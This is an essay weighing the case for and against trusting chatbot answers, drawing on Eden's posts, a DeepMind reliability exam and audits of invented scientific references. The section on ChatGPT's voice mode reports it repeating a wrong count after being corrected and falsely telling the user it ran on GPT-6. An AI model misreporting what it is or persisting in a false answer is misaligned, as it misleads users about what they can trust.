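Late in the 2026 post, Eden revealed that his question had a second answer. Web developers can define their own HTML elements. *Custom elements*, a chapter of the HTML standard maintained by WHATWG, gives the example of flag-icon, which displays a country's flag. Eden explained that a custom element's name must start with a lower-case letter, contain no capitals, and include a dash. That rules out uk and mobi. The dash needn't separate two words. Nielsen pointed out in *Custom Elements Don’t Require a Hyphen as a Separator* that even "h1-" is allowed.

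Ordinary domain endings contain no dashes, but endings in non-Latin scripts do once they are encoded. The internet's address system works with plain Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so it stores these endings in a coded form called Punycode, which always starts with `xn--`. The Hindi ending .कॉम, for example, becomes `xn--11b4c3d`. A developer could use that as the name of a custom element because it starts with a lower-case letter, has no capitals and contains a dash. The same is true of every other encoded ending, and Eden counted more than 150 of them.

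The rules do support him, and his question did say "valid", but this is a strained reading of "HTML5 elements". The hyphen exists to keep custom names apart from HTML's own. According to a passage of the specification that Sean D (2017) quoted in a discussion among its developers, HTML will never add an element with a hyphen in its name. `xn--11b4c3d`, like any other string that follows the rules, is only a name that somebody could give to an element. Until a page's author defines that element, according to WHATWG, the browser treats it as undefined, much like a span, a container with no special meaning.

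Eden's own description of the task is hard to reconcile with the twist. Earlier in the same post, he wrote that a teenager could compare a list of all the domains with a list of every HTML element. No list can contain every custom element, because there is no practical limit to the number of possible names. W3C's *Custom elements* (2016) was still a separate draft two years after HTML5 was finished. But anyone who excluded custom elements because they were not part of HTML5 would also have to exclude the search element, which joined HTML only in 2023.

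If the twist counts, the full answer has more than 165 names, and Eden's list of 15 covers about 9% of them. Siri's copy and GPT-6 Astra's answer, which by his account matched the ordinary list, would fail too. The twist also undermines his reply to the critics of his prompt, because it makes the question ambiguous, with two defensible answers, one eleven times as long as the other. He could have avoided this by asking about elements that the HTML standard itself defines. The ordinary reading is still the sensible one for marking, and most of the mistakes are mistakes on either reading. There is no .code or .nav domain and no app element, and map belongs in both answers.

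## His case against trusting chatbots, and what larger studies show

Eden has never set out his argument in one place, but his posts from 2025 and 2026 contain four claims that fit together:

1. Wrong answers look like right ones, because both come in fluent and confident prose.
2. People often ask about subjects they don't know, so they miss the errors.
3. Answers vary between models and from one occasion to the next, so a user can't tell which to believe.
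4. Checking an answer can take as much effort as doing the work by hand.

If all four hold, someone who needs a correct answer gains little by asking a chatbot. Eden doubts that most people check. In September 2026 he asked how many generated answers had already become "load-bearing without scrutiny".

The domain-name question shows how much work it can take to check a chatbot's answer. A user can easily check whether an entry in a list is false by looking it up, but to find the four names missing from Gemini's extended-thinking answer, a user would have had to repeat the whole job, going through both lists from the start. A question with one short answer, such as a date, doesn't have this problem.

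The argument also depends on how often errors occur and how much they cost, which Eden rarely discusses. Suppose a job takes D minutes by hand and an answer takes C minutes to check. The chatbot is wrong with probability e, and an error that nobody catches costs L minutes. Ignoring the time it takes to ask, the average costs are:

- by hand: D
- chatbot, unchecked: e × L
- chatbot, checked: C + e × D, since the user does the job by hand whenever the answer fails the check

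Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time on a job that would take 20 minutes without it. If an error takes an hour to fix, trusting the answer loses 3 minutes on average, so the chatbot is well worth using. If an error takes two working days to fix, trusting the answer loses about 48 minutes on average, so the chatbot helps only if checking its answer takes less than 19 minutes. Eden's argument is therefore strong where mistakes take a long time to fix and checks are slow, but weak for most idle questions. His own tests provide little evidence of how often chatbots are wrong.

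### Gell-Mann amnesia

The idea that people miss errors on unfamiliar subjects is older than chatbots. In 2002 the novelist Michael Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. For example, a physicist reads a newspaper article about physics, sees that it is full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes an article about foreign affairs.

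In 2025 Eden compared AI to a medical drama. Such a drama's dialogue sounds good to him, but he doesn't know whether it is realistic, and he supposed that real doctors cringe at it. He wanted a new term, related to Gell-Mann amnesia, for how AI is convincing to people who don't understand its reasoning but "close to useless" to people who understand its limitations.

There is a case for a separate term, because Crichton's newspaper reader has seen the errors and forgets them, while somebody who only asks a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects may never see one. One of Eden's readers told him about a friend who had taken a lawyer's advice, then began to doubt the lawyer when ChatGPT answered the same question differently. The reader had suggested that the friend first ask ChatGPT about the friend's own field. That is an easy test and a good habit, although models' abilities vary between subjects.

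In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, an essay on hallucination as a form of misinformation, Shao (2025) cites research in which people based their trust in AI on its fluency, tone and apparent authority, and often overlooked accuracy. This supports Eden's claim that errors are hard to spot. But Shao says the idea that hallucinations are especially persuasive is speculative and still needs testing.

"Close to useless" is harder to defend. A software engineer replied to Eden that ChatGPT had done "phenomenal" work refactoring code (reorganising it without changing what it does). The engineer knew that it made mistakes and corrected them. Eden asked how anyone could know which mistakes they hadn't caught. The engineer answered that thorough testing finds them, as it does with human programmers' mistakes. Testing doesn't find everything, but the answer is fair, and in this case the tool was useful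 because the engineer understood its limitations.

### Command-line switches and code

Eden makes some exceptions. When he can't remember a command-line switch (an option typed after a command to change what it does), he finds AI easier than bad documentation. He also thinks most models are surprisingly decent at writing a function he doesn't know how to write.

A year earlier, in *LLMs are good for coding because your documentation is shit*, Eden (2024) had argued that chatbots help programmers because official documentation is poor. Searching Python's documentation for "adding numbers" turns up nothing useful, he wrote, whereas ChatGPT replies with a short tutorial. He said that programmers hate writing documentation and seldom test it on users, and that this explains the success of Stack Overflow, a site where they answer each other's questions. He conceded that language models are occasionally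 wrong and use a great deal of electricity, but countered that official tutorials are often out of date and that a model will keep answering simple questions for as long as someone asks them. A reader objected that technical writers enjoy writing documentation and that companies could hire them.

These exceptions mostly fit the argument because running the code is an easy way to check it, as it was for the reader who used Copilot to update a .NET project. Switches that delete files are worth looking up first. But in this post Eden also compared the model with what a programmer would otherwise use, and forgave its errors because the tutorials had errors too. He didn't make that allowance in the domain-name test, where he compared the models with a correct list.

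### Eden's standard for journalists

Eden seems to hold people to the same standard. In July 2026, after Britain changed prime minister, he spent an afternoon checking a couple of dozen headlines that relied on unnamed sources. He reported in *Are political journalists always wrong?* (Eden, 2026) that about 85% were completely wrong. The people tipped for jobs didn't get them, and the promised policies never came. He allowed that some rumours might have been true when journalists heard them, but suspected that reporters have an incentive to print the most outrageous rumour over the most accurate one.

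So he is at least as hard on journalists as on chatbots. The figures aren't comparable, though, because a forecast about a reshuffle is much harder to get right than a list of domain names. The sample was also small, and he didn't explain how he chose it. If he checked 24 headlines and found 20 wrong, the true error rate for similar headlines could be from about 63% to 95%. Still, he counted hits and misses, which he hasn't done for any chatbot.

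He then asked somebody to run a local AI model over a few years of newspaper archives and rank political reporters by accuracy. *The Economist* had recently used a language model to score its own old forecasts, and he had enjoyed the result. Comparing thousands of rumours with what happened is the kind of dull, methodical task at which he says chatbots fail. The proposal is still reasonable, because a ranking can be useful despite some errors. If the model misjudged 5% of stories at random, a reporter who was right 15% of the time would score 18.5%, far below a colleague who was right half the time. One reader soon tried a small version with ChatGPT on reports about whom Andy Burnham would appoint as Chancellor.

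### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind published much better figures on simple questions on 24 November 2026, when it released a test of 544 elementary prompts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave the test to 18 models from leading companies to find out whether a model that can answer such questions does so every time. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

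They used two main measures. The usual one, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that are correct. The strict one, family pass⁴, groups the prompts into 136 families of four closely related questions. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, or 16 out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴.

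Small error rates add up quickly when every answer has to be right. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent tries right with probability

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

and sixteen with probability 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61. At the same accuracy, somebody who asks 23 such questions is more likely than not to get at least one wrong answer.

The leaders' 85.8% is far above 61%, so their errors must cluster in certain families rather than being spread evenly over the exam. A model fails repeatedly in those families and gets most of the others right every time. This partly contradicts Eden's picture of a machine whose answers vary unpredictably each time. It also means that asking again is a poor check, since the same question may well produce another wrong answer.

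Accuracy varies widely between models. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 18 models, with 92.4% on the strict measure. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions, directions and paths, and miscounted objects. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts with a picture and 228 with text only. On these figures, the models went wrong at least about twice as often on prompts with pictures. Extra reasoning time also helped much less with pictures than with text. Eden's newspaper clipping was a picture, but his domain question was plain text, so the exam's worst results don't apply directly to that question.

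These figures don't measure how often chatbots get everyday questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure would look absurd for such a capable system. They started from failures that people shared on social media, which is close to how Eden's readers come across his examples. The models also couldn't search the web or run code. But 432 of the 544 prompts are private, so no model could look up their answers the way Siri looked up answers on Eden's site.

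### The model behind ChatGPT's voice mode

Scores like these help only users who know which model is answering. In September 2026 a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It said three, and repeated that answer each time Husk objected, even after spelling the word correctly with all four e's. It also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6, then OpenAI's newest model.

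It didn't, Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. An OpenAI employee explained that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand hard questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so here. Husk asked why a user's objection didn't trigger a handover, and the employee called this a "good point".

The clip is weak evidence about GPT-6, which was never given the question, and one clip can't support Landymore's conclusion that chatbots are as prone as ever to such mistakes. But it is good evidence for Eden's claim that users can't tell which answers to believe. Husk asked the product what it was and got a false answer, much as Eden had about Copilot's settings. Anyone who had read about GPT-6's abilities would have trusted the voice for the wrong reason.

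### Invented references in scientific papers

Exams measure what models get wrong, but not whether anybody notices. Scientific references are a good place to check this, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review.

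They first searched for each title in two large indexes of scholarly work and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team searched Google Scholar for the rest.

An unmatched reference isn't necessarily an invention, since people misspell titles and cite obscure works. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how many references went unmatched before ChatGPT existed, treated that as the normal level of error, and counted only the excess. The excess grew fastest from the middle of 2024. In August 2025 it stood as follows:

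| Collection | Share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming that the trend continued through the last months of the year. The method can't identify which individual references are invented. The link to language models is a correlation, though a convincing one, because the excess was higher in fields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. The team looked only for titles that don't exist, so they would have missed a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain.

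A second study also found a rise, but a much smaller one. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In the least affected collection in the larger audit, the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by two percentage points, or one paper in 50. The difference may be partly because Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, and an invented paper is less likely to have one.

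The audit doesn't measure how often chatbots make errors, because most of those 111 million references did not come from a chatbot. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, researchers asked chatbots for references, and the chatbots invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of them, depending on the model and the date. Shao cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of references on topics where scientists broadly agree.

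The audit does strongly support Eden's claim that people accept whatever looks like an answer. Authors are responsible for their references and can look up a title in seconds, yet the invented ones got through. They were usually mixed in with many genuine references, which made them harder to notice. Authors who cited them had published less before 2023 than comparable colleagues (62.1% less on arXiv), which is consistent with people missing errors in a literature they don't know well. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references also passed arXiv's moderators. When they traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to the published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

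### The case for trusting chatbots more

The opposing case starts with the accuracy of current models. The best ones got 96% to 98% of single attempts right on an exam made of questions that earlier models had gotten wrong. Faisal reports that the human raters who vetted the seed questions averaged 90.8%, although they weren't asked each question four times.

The site for SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, used to carry the claim that ordinary people outperformed every model, but that claim is now crossed out. The human average was 83.7%, from only nine participants, and Claude Fable had already reached 81.9%. A good chatbot is often more reliable than a guess or a hurried search.

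Many chatbots also search the web and link to their sources. The reader who had defended them on well-covered subjects also asked ChatGPT how to keep a charger from falling out of an aeroplane socket and how Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore are related. The answers were accurate, came with links and took less time than sorting through search results. This counts directly against Eden's argument, because links let someone who doesn't know a subject check a single fact in a few seconds. They help less with a list, because they don't show what it leaves out.

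As with Siri's answer, however, whether a reader can catch an error by following the link depends on the linked page. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees that power computers, and presented it as fact. A reader who followed that link would probably have seen the joke. But a linked page can also repeat the error. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian aarontay described a paper that doesn't exist but had 43 citations on Google Scholar, some apparently from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. The early ones probably came from people copying references without reading them. When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it said the paper existed and linked to a web page that only cited the same nonexistent paper. The paid version sometimes recognized that the paper was fake.

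In their audit, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as genuine if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. A reference to a nonexistent paper would therefore have counted as real if enough people had copied it, so their estimate is probably too low.

Some academic search tools largely avoid the problem by never letting the model write a reference. In one such design, described by aarontay, the tool searches a fixed database of real papers and attaches a code to each passage it finds. The model cites passages only by these codes. An ordinary program then checks that each code belongs to a passage from the search and replaces it with the full reference. An invented code fails the check, so an invented paper can't appear in the answer. A chatbot that searches the open web can't easily do the same because it has no fixed list of genuine sources to check against.

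Even this design can't stop a model from misreporting what a real paper found. Programs that compare a claim with its source catch only some of these errors, so a careful reader still has to open the paper and find the passage. This may take a minute for a date and an hour for the result of a clinical trial.
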